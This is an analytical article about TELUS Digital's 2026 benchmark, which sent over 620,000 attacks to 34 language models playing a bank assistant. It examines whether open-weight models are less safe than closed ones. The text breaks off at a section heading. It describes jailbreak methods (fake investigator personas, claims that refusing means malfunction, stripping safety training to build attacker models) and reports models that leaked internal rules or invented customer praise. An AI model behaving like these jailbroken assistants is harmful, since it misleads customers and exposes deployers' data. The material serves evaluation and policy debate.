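# The TELUS Digital safety benchmark of 34 AI models and whether open models are less safe

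## What TELUS Digital published and the terms needed to read it

The GenAI Safety Model Benchmark is a security test of large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, publishes it. For the second edition, published in spring 2026, the company's researchers set up 34 models as a bank's assistant and sent them more than 620,000 hostile messages. The results bear on an older dispute among companies that buy AI and governments that regulate it about whether models that anyone can download are less safe than models that stay on their developers' servers. TELUS Digital concluded that downloadable models need not be less safe, although those in its test failed more often on average. Other testers have reached harsher conclusions about downloadable models.

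### The company and its interests

TELUS Digital handles customer service and builds software for other companies, moderates online content, and prepares data for AI developers. It was called TELUS International until 2024. Its parent, the telecommunications company TELUS, took full ownership on October 31, 2025, according to the law firm Torys' notice *TELUS acquires full ownership of TELUS Digital* (2025).

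TELUS Digital's product Fuel iX Fortify automates red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. TELUS Digital (2025) launched Fortify on October 1, 2025, and said it sends thousands of attacks to a chatbot within minutes. The software can write new attacks for each session or rerun old ones to track a system over time, and it can derive its targets from the customer's code of conduct. An early customer, a publicly funded Canadian health authority, used Fortify to test a chatbot that gives career advice to people looking for health care jobs, and cut its testing time by 97%.

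TELUS Digital (2026) said in the press release for the second edition that its researchers drew the benchmark from the company's product Fortify, which includes an AI model customized to write attacks. TELUS Digital's *Fortify 15.0 shows where your models stand* announced that customers could use the same attack set, scoring and method on their own chatbots to see where they would rank beside the 34 published models.

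This gives TELUS Digital a commercial interest in finding that every model has weaknesses and that a single test before launch cannot find them, because companies would then need a product that tests all the time. In the press release, TELUS Digital draws that conclusion and recommends Fortify by name. Its interest is a reason to look closely at anything in the method that raises failure rates for all models, such as a strict rule for what counts as a failure. It is less of a reason to doubt the ranking, since Fortify sells equally well whichever model comes first.

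A different interest could also affect the ranking, because TELUS Digital sells training data to at least some of the developers whose models it ranks. Its web page *Data solutions that power AGI and GenAI* shows the logos of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta under a heading about the world's top AI labs. Google and Meta both have models in the benchmark. According to the annual report for 2024, the last full year before the buyout, Google accounted for about 14.3% of revenue, second only to the parent company's 24.7% (TELUS International, 2025). Total revenue that year was $2.7 billion, so Google paid somewhat under $400 million for all services, including those other than training data. On the fourth-quarter earnings call, TELUS International said that revenue from Google had grown 7% over the year and pointed to continued momentum in AI data projects.

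TELUS Digital sells safety work to AI developers, among other services. Its data page describes one project that delivered 40,000 hostile prompts in several languages to strengthen a client's safeguards, and another that supplied more than 12,500 safety judgments on two models for a "prominent foundation-model provider". TELUS Digital names neither client. If such material was used to train a model on the list, that model may have been trained against attacks of a style the benchmark also uses.

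TELUS Digital also runs Fuel iX, a platform that gives businesses access to more than 50 language models from several providers and that it advertises as model-neutral. According to Google Cloud's *TELUS*, the company built the platform on Google's cloud service and includes Anthropic's Claude among the models. Offering models from several providers gives TELUS Digital some reason to prefer the finding that no whole class of models is off limits.

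None of this is evidence that anyone altered a score. The ties could also bias the results in different directions, since the Google models in the test are closed and the Meta models are downloadable. But TELUS Digital is a vendor studying a market in which it sells to competing developers. Its press release mentions training data for "the world's largest AI frontier models" but leaves out which of the ranked developers buy it.

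### The terms

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them by tiny amounts, many times over, until the model's output is good. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think tank's paper on downloadable AI, describes them as the numbers that define a model's behavior by adjusting how it weighs different parts of its input. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. TELUS Digital's *620,000 AI attacks*, a summary of the second edition, defines a small model as one with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

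An **open-weight model** is one whose developer has released these numbers, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it, including by removing its safeguards, without the developer knowing. A **closed model** is available only through the developer's own service or hosts the developer has licensed, so the provider can refuse service or change the model at any time.

TELUS Digital calls the first kind "open-source" and the second "proprietary". It uses "open-source" loosely. In ordinary software, the term means that the programmers have published the code from which others can rebuild the program. A developer that releases a model's weights has often kept back the training data and code that produced them, and may attach conditions to their use. For most questions about safety, the weights matter most because they are enough for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished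 model on new data. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model on its old contracts to get drafts in the house style. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. TELUS Digital's *Is your AI secure or do you just hope it is?* lists this effect among the report's subjects. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but on their own machines and under their own rules.

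The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it. It is like a branch manager telling a new teller to help with lost cards, give no tax advice, and never discuss one customer with another. In the benchmark, a system prompt gave each model its role at the bank and specified which topics to discuss or avoid.

A **jailbreak** is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed not to do. An attacker can put everything into a single message or, in a multi-turn attack, build up to the request over several.

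A **guardrail** is a filter or check outside the model that screens both the messages sent to it and its replies. It might block a known form of attack, mask account numbers before they reach the model, or stop a toxic or forbidden reply before the customer sees it. Guardrails matter for reading any ranking of models because a business can use strong guardrails with a weak model. TELUS Digital makes the same point when it sells Fortify 15.0, saying that an industry benchmark measures models as their developers release them, without the controls that a particular company adds.

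*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) divides automated red teaming into three parts: a generator that writes the attacks, a target that receives them, and a **judge** that decides whether each attack worked. The judge is usually another AI model, because people could not read hundreds of thousands of replies. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled all three roles. A strict judge and a lenient one can score the same replies very differently.

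The **attack success rate**, or ASR, is the share of hostile prompts to which a model gives a response that the judge scores as unsafe. If 1,000 prompts produce 199 unsafe responses, the ASR is 19.9%. A lower ASR is safer. The figure depends on the prompts used, so an ASR from one test does not carry over to another with different attacks. ASR also does not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests. A model that declined every request would score 0% but be useless to a bank. Researchers call the milder form of this problem over-refusal, as when an assistant will not explain how to report a stolen card because the message contains the word "stolen".

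A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so an attack may succeed on one try and fail on the next. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* uses $\theta$ for the chance that an attack succeeds on a single try, estimates it by repeating the attack, and then looks at how the values are distributed across the whole set of attacks. The average $\theta$ is the ASR a tester should expect from trying every attack once, but very different sets of values can have the same average. Suppose two attacks each work half the time on one model, while on another model one always works and the other never does. Both models have an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who has found the right prompt can rely on it only against the second. Michael Freenor, who manages applied AI at TELUS Digital, said in an Enterprise Security Tech interview, *Why ASR Distributions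 Are the Next Big Step*, that repetition matters in practice because a single try can miss a real weakness through bad luck.

A **reasoning model** has learned to work through a problem in writing before answering, whereas other models start their answer immediately.

### The two editions

TELUS Digital published the first edition in November 2025. It covered 24 models from five providers, all based in the United States, and every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks. TELUS Digital's *State of GenAI safety and security* reports attack success rates from 1.13% to 64.13%. Only two of the 24 models were open-weight, far too few to compare open models with closed ones.

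*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) describes tests of 24 models in the role of a bank's customer-service assistant. Milton Leal, the lead applied AI researcher at TELUS Digital, published it on the trade site Corporate Compliance Insights on January 21, 2026. Some assistants gave a supposed researcher the formula for scoring a borrower's credit, including the weight of each factor. One wrote out internal eligibility rules meant for staff after a request that seemed to be about formatting. Another invented several paragraphs of praise from nonexistent customers after the attacker suggested that refusing would be a sign of malfunction. Some said they could not help and then helped, a pattern that TELUS Digital later named "refuse-but-engage" and whose scoring is open to dispute. The most effective categories of attack succeeded more than 30% of the time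 on average.

Leal does not say whether the credit formula came from material the testers had given the assistant or whether the model made it up. This matters to a bank because a real formula would be a leaked secret, while an invented one would mislead customers but not help a fraudster learn the real rules.

Leal attributed the results more to poor implementation than to flaws in particular models, saying that banks have put chatbots into service without adequate guardrails or clear accountability. The article describes three kinds of problem: wrong or incomplete guidance, leaks of sensitive material, and deployments that keep too few records to reconstruct a mistake. The point about records may well be right, but it concerns how banks run their systems, which attacks on 24 models in a simulated bank could not have measured. Leal also understates the differences between models. All 24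 played the same role, and the weakest failed more than fifty times as often as the strongest. Since the testers held implementation roughly constant, the choice of model must have mattered a good deal.

The report on the second edition is dated April 2026, and the press release followed on May 26. The number of providers doubled to ten, now including European and Chinese developers, and the number of models rose to 34. More important for the dispute over openness, 14 of the models were open-weight and could be compared with the 20 closed models for the first time.

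TELUS Digital found that attackers exploited open-weight models more often on average than closed ones, but that whether a model is open or closed does not drive its risk. It also found that reasoning models were much harder to exploit, with an attack success rate of 19.9%, compared with 55.1% for other models, and that smaller models were consistently the most vulnerable, among both open-weight and closed models.

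## How the 34 models were tested and what the results were

### From system prompt to score

The researchers had all 34 models act as a bank's assistant, under a system prompt that listed permitted and forbidden topics. TELUS Digital chose this setup because companies usually put a model inside an application, such as a service chatbot, whose instructions change how the model behaves.

Bret Kinsella, who runs the Fuel iX business, said in the TELUS Digital podcast episode *How well have you tested your CX AI models, chatbots and agents?* that ordinary language models make poor attackers. Developers add safe behavior in the last stage of training, which interferes when a model has to play a malicious user. To generate attacks, Kinsella's team therefore took existing open models, undid the safety training, and retrained them to imitate attackers. Anyone with a model's weights can attempt the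 same thing, but the benchmark does not measure that danger because the researchers attacked each model with its safeguards in place.

Fortify, the product behind the benchmark, makes an attack by combining a harmful objective with a deceptive way of asking. TELUS Digital's *AI red teaming evidence your auditors can trust* gives the example of an attacker who wants a banking assistant to explain how to get into someone else's account. A blunt attacker asks directly, while a better one poses as a fraud investigator with a deadline and is polite and specific. The researchers curated 750 attacks in 15 categories from material of this kind. TELUS Digital has not said publicly how they chose them. If they favored attacks that had already worked on certain models, those models would look worse than they should.

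The categories include theft of protected information, fraud, cybersecurity, political manipulation, discrimination, self-harm and terrorism. Almost every developer trains its models not to help terrorists, whatever the system prompt contains. Other requests are off limits mainly because the bank prohibits them. A model can therefore fail because its safety training is weak or because it follows a deployer's instructions badly, and the overall attack success rate counts both kinds of failure. This may matter especially for small models, since TELUS Digital found that they follow the system prompt less consistently.

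The podcast's host described the tests as "single attacks, each repeated multiple times", which suggests that each attack was one message rather than a conversation. A judge scored each reply. Suppose a message asks how criminals impersonate bank staff, supposedly for a training course. A reply that declines and stops passes. A reply that explains the tricks fails, which TELUS Digital calls direct compliance. A reply that says "I can't help with that" but then describes the usual tricks also fails, and is labeled refuse-but-engage. TELUS Digital reasoned that a truly safe refusal should go no further than declining.

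A model's attack success rate is thus the sum of its direct compliance rate and its refuse-but-engage rate. Two models could both score 40% even if one's failures were nearly all direct compliance and the other's were nearly all refuse-but-engage. TELUS Digital published a chart showing this split for the models, but the text of its public summary doesn't include the figures.

The judge's own mistakes affect the scores too, and they matter most for the safest models. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe replies, $s$ the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The measured rate is then

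$$\text{measured ASR} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If the judge wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as unsafe, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would still score 1%. The lowest score in the benchmark was 1.3%. TELUS Digital's claim that every model was exploitable therefore depends, at least for the models at the top of the ranking, on the judge's error rate, which the company has not published. The error rate would have to be very large to matter for a model that scored 60%.

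### How often each attack ran

Testing 34 models with 750 attacks gives 25,500 pairs of attack and model. The 620,000 tests average 24.3 per pair, so each attack probably ran about 24 times against each model. TELUS Digital has publicly confirmed that it repeated the attacks, but not how many times. Because the average isn't a whole number, the researchers may have run some pairs more often than others, or the total may include tests outside these pairs.

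*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, an earlier paper by the same team, describes a similar procedure. The researchers sent each of 384 attacks 50 times, with identical wording and no earlier conversation, for a total of 19,200 tests. By the fiftieth run, further repetition hardly changed the estimate for any attack. The paper makes the reading of "about 24 runs" plausible, but it describes a different experiment, so it doesn't establish what the team did in 2026.

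Kinsella said that some models in the benchmark blocked an attack nine times and failed on the tenth. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing it, but trying it 24 times cuts that chance to about 8%, since $0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$. Kinsella said on the podcast that a company needs between 20 and 72 tests, so the benchmark's 24 or so would be near the low end of what he recommends.

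Because the attacks were repeated, a success rate could mean either the share of all tries that succeeded or the share of attacks that succeeded at least once. If every attack had a 5% chance of success on each try, the first figure would be about 5%, and the second would be about 71% over 24 runs. TELUS Digital's public definition, the percentage of prompts that got past a model's safety controls, fits either meaning. It probably refers to the share of tries, because the 2025 paper calculated the rate that way and the press release describes models that engaged with harmful requests "more than 90% of the time".

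The total of 620,000 also makes the results look more precise than they are. Write $n$ for the number of different attacks and $m$ for the number of times each one runs, with $\theta$ again standing for an attack's chance of success on one try. If the attacks are a random sample of all those the generator could write, the uncertainty in a model's score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{n} + \frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{nm}.$$

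More runs shrink only the second term. The first term comes from chance in which attacks the researchers picked, so only more attacks can reduce it. The 2025 paper used 384 attacks because that number keeps the margin of error within five percentage points. By the same formula, 750 attacks give a margin of up to 3.6 points for a model that fails half the time and up to 1.2 points for one that fails 3% of the time. If the researchers divided the attacks evenly, each category has only 50, and the margin for one model in one category could reach 14 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model was tested on the same attacks.

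The sample is even smaller for comparing open and closed models. The tests score each of the 34 models fairly well, but the comparison has only 14 models on one side and 20 on the other, no matter how many messages the researchers sent. The models are also not independent cases, since those from one developer often share training data and methods.

### Which models took part

TELUS Digital listed ten model families. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini come from American developers that mostly sell access to closed models. Meta's LLaMA is also American, and Mistral is French. The other five are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE, ByteDance's Seed, Zhipu AI's GLM and 01.AI's Yi.

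Readers cannot tell from the family names which 14 models were open-weight, because several of these developers release the weights of only some of their models. TELUS Digital singled out only one open model in its announcement, GLM 4.7, a large model from Zhipu AI.

The benchmark did not test models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, or from xAI, the American company behind Grok. It included Google's Gemini but not Gemma, Google's open-weight family. A company choosing an open model in 2026 would probably have shortlisted DeepSeek or Moonshot's Kimi. Leaving them out could have raised or lowered the average for open models.

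### The scores

TELUS Digital gives these figures in the text of its press release and web pages:

| Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Safest model, one of the Claude family | 1.3% |
| Least safe model, not named in the announcement | 92.9% |
| Ten safest models, five of them Claude | below 5% each |
| Reasoning models, average | 19.9% |
| Other models, average | 55.1% |
| Models with 10 billion parameters or fewer | 86% |
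| OpenAI's models, from safest to least safe | 9.7% to 65.7% |
| Chinese models compared with Western ones | 7.7 points apart |
| Open-weight models, average | not given |
| Closed models, average | not given |

The safest model would give about ten unsafe replies in one pass through the 750 attacks, and the least safe would give nearly 700. Ten models scored below 5%, which shows that a developer can build a model that resists most of these attacks. TELUS Digital also reported that most of the models popular in live products scored well above 40%, but it did not say which models it counted as popular.

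TELUS Digital found a 35-point gap between reasoning models and the rest. The gap appeared in all 15 categories, so a few unusual categories cannot explain it. Small models gave unsafe replies to about six in seven attacks, and among open models, the smallest had even higher rates. Neither comparison shows what caused the difference, because reasoning models and small models each differ from other models in more than one way.

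The press release is inconsistent about what best predicted a model's safety. Its opening summary lists reasoning and size, while the main text adds the approach of the team that built the model. The results give some support to this third factor. Anthropic built half of the top ten models, and OpenAI's results spanned a wider range than any other provider's. TELUS Digital attributed OpenAI's range to some models favoring flexibility over strict controls, but it published no test of that explanation.

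Anthropic's results also strongly affect any comparison of open and closed models. Five Claude models with rates below 5% make up a quarter of the closed group. Leaving them out would raise the closed average by about a third, minus a percentage point or so. If that average were 30%, for example, the other 15 closed models would average between 38% and 40%. For a buyer who has ruled out Claude, the remaining closed models are therefore less safe on average than the group average suggests.

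The models did worst on privacy, fraud and cybersecurity, and every model failed some of the attacks in each category. This is a problem for banks, which hold personal data and are likely targets for fraud. Developers had made more progress on preventing political manipulation. According to TELUS Digital, even the strongest models for businesses had failure rates of 1% to 4%, depending on the category.

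Newer models generally resisted attacks better than older ones, but some high-performing models, which TELUS Digital did not name in the announcement, did worse than the versions they replaced. The worst score in the benchmark rose from 64.13% in the first edition to 92.9% in the second. This does not mean that models in general became less safe, because the second edition included far more open models, and the small ones among them could account for the rise.

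TELUS Digital found Chinese and Western models 7.7 points apart and attributed nearly all of the difference to the larger number of small models in the Chinese group. Leal said in TELUS Digital's *8 insights from Uncharted* that models of the same size had essentially the same safety profile wherever they came from. Leal guesses that this is because many Chinese models are distillations of Western ones, meaning that their developers trained them on the Western models' output, but the benchmark did not test this. Comparing models of similar size is the right way to check whether a label such as "Chinese" matters in itself, but TELUS Digital gives no figure from such a comparison for open and closed models in the text of its public summaries.

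### "Not always less safe" and "no less safe"

TELUS Digital made three claims about openness in its press release, and they need different kinds of evidence. In the heading, it claims that open-source models are "not always less safe". A single good open model is enough to establish that, and GLM 4.7 did better than many closed models. Below the heading, TELUS Digital concedes that attackers exploited open models more often on average, then adds that "the source of a model is not what drives risk". Neither GLM 4.7's result nor the average can establish this causal claim. That would require comparing open and closed models that are alike in other respects.

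Some of the trade press simplified these statements and made them more favorable to open models. Open Source For You's *GLM 4.7 Beats Several Proprietary AI Models In TELUS Digital Security Study* (2026) carried a headline saying the benchmark had found open models "No Less Safe Than Proprietary Rivals". As a statement about the two groups, that contradicts TELUS Digital's finding that open models did worse on average. The article itself is more careful and calls open models "not inherently less safe", but it never mentions the average difference.

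ISE Magazine's *TELUS Digital Releases 2026 GenAI Safety Benchmark Covering 34 Leading AI Models* also left out the average and reported that open models are not inherently less secure. According to an editor's note, the magazine produced the piece with generative AI tools and its staff edited it. The claim is defensible because of the word "inherently", since a group can do worse for reasons unrelated to openness, but a hurried reader would still conclude that the test had found no difference. CMOtech reported in one sentence that attackers exploited open models more often on average and that source type was not the main driver of risk.

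A company that picked an open model based on the headline alone, and picked a small one because it is cheap to run, would get a model from the group that failed 86% of the time. The open model GLM 4.7 failed less often than many closed models.

### What outsiders can check

TELUS Digital distributes the full report through a form on its website. According to the press release, the report contains the detailed rankings, the results by category and the methodology. The openly available material includes charts of the attack success rates of all 34 models, overall and by category, but its text gives only a few of those scores. The text also omits the averages for open and closed models, the wording of the system prompt, the identity of the judge and the number of runs. Without the two averages, a reader cannot tell from the text how large a gap "more often on average" describes. TELUS Digital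 mentions an industry median of 31% in advertising its software, but it uses the figure to illustrate why a customer might want a comparison and does not present it as a result.

A researcher would need the attacks and the models' replies, as well as the scores, to check the scoring independently. TELUS Digital does not list the attacks or the replies among the report's contents. Only Fortify 15.0 customers can repeat some of the testing, by rerunning the attack set through the product.

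TELUS Digital has since changed Fortify, the tool that writes the attacks. Version 15.1 expanded the possible combinations of objective and deception from 6,944 to 56,925. TELUS Digital reports that, in its own tests, the share of generated attacks that followed their assigned tactic rose from 40.8% to 76.4%, and that the new version produced about nine times as many critical findings on identical combinations. If the April attacks came from an earlier version, many models would probably score worse against the new ones. The researchers may have removed the poorest attacks when they curated the 750, so the difference could be smaller for the benchmark than for the product. Nothing published so far shows whether stronger attacks would change the models' ranking.

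TELUS Digital has also given two incompatible descriptions of what the benchmark measures. On the download page, it criticizes other benchmarks for testing models in isolation with a fixed set of prompts, and promises "real attack data from real production conditions". In its later announcement of Fortify 15.0, it says that industry benchmarks measure "the models as released". The later description is more accurate. The models had a role and a list of permitted topics, which is more than many safety tests provide, but the published account mentions no customers, account data, connected tools or guardrails. The 750 attacks were also a fixed set, as they had to be for the scores to be comparable.

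The numbers are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular bank's chatbot will fail. Guardrails could lower that rate, and a rare failure could be much more expensive if the chatbot has access to real accounts.

The gap between open and closed models may also partly reflect how the models were hosted. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and Kinsella said on the podcast that hosts sometimes make changes without the customer's knowledge that alter the output. TELUS Digital has not said publicly who hosted the 14 open models or with what settings. Developers of closed models may run their own filters on the service through which testers reach the model. If some did so here, part of the closed models' advantage came from those filters rather than the models, and a company could narrow the gap by adding a similar filter to an open model.

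## The case that openness does not make a model less safe

### The argument from training

Before developers release a model, they train it to refuse certain requests, and this training changes the model's weights. Publishing the weights does not change them, so a copy given the same system prompt, message and settings is as likely to refuse as the original on the developer's servers. On this view, if most attacks succeed against an open model, the cause is how its developer trained it, and just as many would succeed if the weights had stayed secret.

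The argument applies only to unaltered models. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, which is central to the case against open models. A bank has no reason to do that to its own chatbot, so the unaltered version is the one that matters to it, unless it fine-tunes the model for other purposes.

The best evidence for the argument comes from two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained them with techniques similar to those it used for its closed model o3, then compared them with another closed model, o4-mini. The larger open model nearly matched o4-mini in general ability.

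| Share of tests failed | gpt-oss-120b (open) | gpt-oss-20b (open) | o4-mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, across four kinds of harmful content | 0.7% to 2.1% | 1.8% to 4.0% | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| User tries to extract the system prompt | 16.8% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| User tries to override a rule in the system prompt | 22.0% | 36.1% | 8.3% |

The larger open model resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. On a harder set of conversations that resembled real use, it gave fewer unsafe replies than o4-mini in nine of eleven categories. For harassment and threats, for example, 16.8% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 30.5% of o4-mini's.

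But both open models were much worse at keeping to a system prompt when a user tried to get around it. This matters for TELUS Digital's test because the system prompt contained the bank's rules. OpenAI said the cause needed more research, and warned that a business might be less able to stop jailbreaks of these models by adding instructions to the system prompt. It also said businesses could fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter.

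A defender of the argument from training can reply that following a system prompt is also a trained skill, and that OpenAI did not train this skill as well in its open models. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because it did not use open and closed releases of the same model. OpenAI also graded its own models against its own policies.

Whoever runs an open model can affect its safety without changing the weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system instructions over a user's, using a special format that labels who wrote each message. If a company hosting the model gets the format wrong, it may lose some of that protection.

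### Open models that beat closed ones

TELUS Digital's main example is GLM 4.7, an open model that resisted attacks better than many closed ones. This shows that open models are not always weaker, and it suggests that good training can outweigh whatever disadvantage openness brings.

The security company F5's monthly security ranking provides a similar example. According to F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the July ranking covered 55 models, and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra came fourth with a score of 83.68, where higher is safer. Only three Claude models scored higher, the best with 93.08. Nemotron finished ahead of the current flagship models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and its score was the highest F5 had given an open-weight model.

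In the same ranking, Zhipu AI's newer GLM-5.2 scored only 46.58, although CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that it probably resists hijacking attempts better than other open models. The closed Grok 4.3 scored 16.25. Two open models were 37 points apart and closed models were up to 77 points apart, so a buyer can infer little about a model's score from the fact that it is open. F5 sells AI security products and is a partner in an alliance for open security tools that NVIDIA announced in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. This calls for some caution about a high score for an NVIDIA model, but GLM-5.2's low score shows that F5 does not favor every open model.

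Beyond the example of GLM 4.7, TELUS Digital names reasoning, size and the developer's approach as the strongest predictors of safety. Its summary of the results says that size mattered more than whether a model was open or closed. Readers cannot check this because the averages for open and closed models are missing.

A developer's approach to safety may also depend on whether it plans to publish the weights. A company that sells access to its model sees the attacks users attempt, can train against them, and gets blamed when the model misbehaves. Once a company gives its weights away, it sees less of how the model is used, and it may have less reason to pay for safety training. If so, poor training would still be the cause of the failures, but open models would be less safe on average because their developers train them less thoroughly. The benchmark does not measure how much each developer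 spent on safety, so it cannot test this explanation.

### Why the comparison of Chinese and Western models is a different question

TELUS Digital attributed the 7.7-point gap between Chinese and Western models to small models in the Chinese group. The comparison groups models by where their developers are based, which does not separate open models from closed ones, because the Western group included both Meta's open models and Anthropic's closed ones. The gap is easy to mistake for a finding about openness because many of the best-known open models are Chinese.

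The explanation is believable, because a few small models are enough to produce a gap of that size. Suppose each group had 17 models, and in both groups small models failed 86% of the time and all others failed 35%. Replacing two larger models in one group with small ones would raise that group's average failure rate by 6 points, and replacing three would raise it by 9.

Chance could also explain the gap. The 34 scores run from 1.3% to 92.9%. If their standard deviation is around 30 points, two random groups of 17 would differ by at least 7.7 points nearly half the time. Variation this large could also easily hide a real difference of several points between countries, so TELUS Digital's statement that geography "does not impact safety" is too strong.

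The comparison is useful in the dispute over openness mainly as a precedent, because "open" could be another label that stops mattering after controlling for size.

### Closed models that were cheap to break

Keeping a model closed does not by itself make it hard to break. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested four leading closed models and found that two were not hard to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published on July 29, 2026, reports the results.

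The researchers ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against the models under identical conditions, to see whether the models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They looked for what they call a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one.

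This cost measures something different from an attack success rate (ASR). A model with an ASR of 5% resists 95% of attacks, but it could still be cheap to break if the other 5% include a universal jailbreak that is easy to find.

The researchers needed $58 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every area tested, for xAI's Grok 4.5, and $24 to find a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone. They also jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

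These costs are for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also tested only some known methods, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses it missed.

Other testers have found similar weaknesses. In August, F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the technology company Cisco (Conley and Chang, 2026), describes how the safeguards of leading closed models fail when an attacker keeps trying.

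FAR.AI's results show that keeping weights secret does not by itself make a model hard to jailbreak. All four models were closed, so the results do not show how open models compare. FAR.AI also tested each developer's whole set of safeguards, which can include filters and monitoring as well as trained refusals. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak even though their developers could add filters and monitoring. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have resisted jailbreaking better partly because of protections that would not come with a downloaded copy.

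Grok may soon provide a more direct test. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, according to NVIDIA. If it publishes a version that testers have already attacked through the company's service, they could run the same attacks on the downloaded copy. If the argument from training is right, the results should be the same, apart from the effect of any filters on the service.

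Most comparisons of open and closed models do not separate training from filters in this way. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduces a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). For this index, the company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety filters. It chose this setup to imitate what a motivated attacker could do, and the setup suits that purpose. But closed models may score better on such an index because of their filters, as they may have in TELUS Digital's test.

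### The defense by open-model developers

Companies that release or profit from open models usually make a broader argument than the one from training. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated July 24, 2026 and hosted by Microsoft, argues that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may be unable to see how they fail. The signers include Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as well as OpenAI and Google. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot take back a released model and altered copies are hard to trace, but argue that openness lets many more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

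The signers compare this to open-source software, whose users can inspect the code and fix its flaws. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fixing a jailbreak requires retraining the model or building a filter, while a programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting a few lines and sending everyone the repair. Users who already have the old weights may also never switch to the safer version.

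NVIDIA disputes the claim that open models are "inherently less safe". It grants that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but argues that closing the weights does not eliminate such risks, and that safety also depends on the permissions, guardrails and logs around a model. It cites a break-in at Hugging Face, where closed AI tools blocked the investigation because they could not distinguish the defenders from the attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The case shows that refusing more often can make a model less useful for security, but not that GLM-5.2 would have resisted attacks on itself.

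Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not object to openness as such, although his company sells closed models and he has warned about the dangers of powerful AI. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban. His position leaves room for disagreement about which capabilities are dangerous.

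### The marginal-risk argument

Another defense of open models is that, although people will misuse some of them, a release should be judged by how much harm it adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If criminals can already get the same help from another model or a search engine, one more model that offers it adds little risk.

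OpenAI used this reasoning before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also uses a version of the closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. On most tests of biological knowledge, at least one existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to make open models much more capable in biology.

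The comparison depends on when it is made. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they raised the baseline enough that gpt-oss looked less significant. Each developer can compare its model with the previous release while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises this objection, noting that small increases can add up over time. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would raise it by 63%.

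There is also little evidence about how large these increases are. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, and a comparison at release cannot show how much harm later changes to the model might enable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Marginal risk is a sensible way to frame the question, but nobody has measured it well enough to show that open releases in general are harmless.

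The argument also matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict a model than to a bank choosing a chatbot, because the government needs to know what criminals could use instead. The bank needs to know how often the chatbot will fail, and it doesn't help the bank that criminals could find equally weak models elsewhere.

### Why openness could still have an effect

The examples of strong open models and weak closed ones show that openness is not enough to make a model weak, but openness could still have an effect. Suppose open models received less safety training, and this added ten percentage points to each one's attack success rate. A model that would otherwise have scored 10% would score 20%, still far better than most of the popular models in TELUS Digital's test, which scored above 40%. GLM 4.7 could therefore beat many closed models even if openness made models less safe on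 average.

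## The case that open-weight models are less safe

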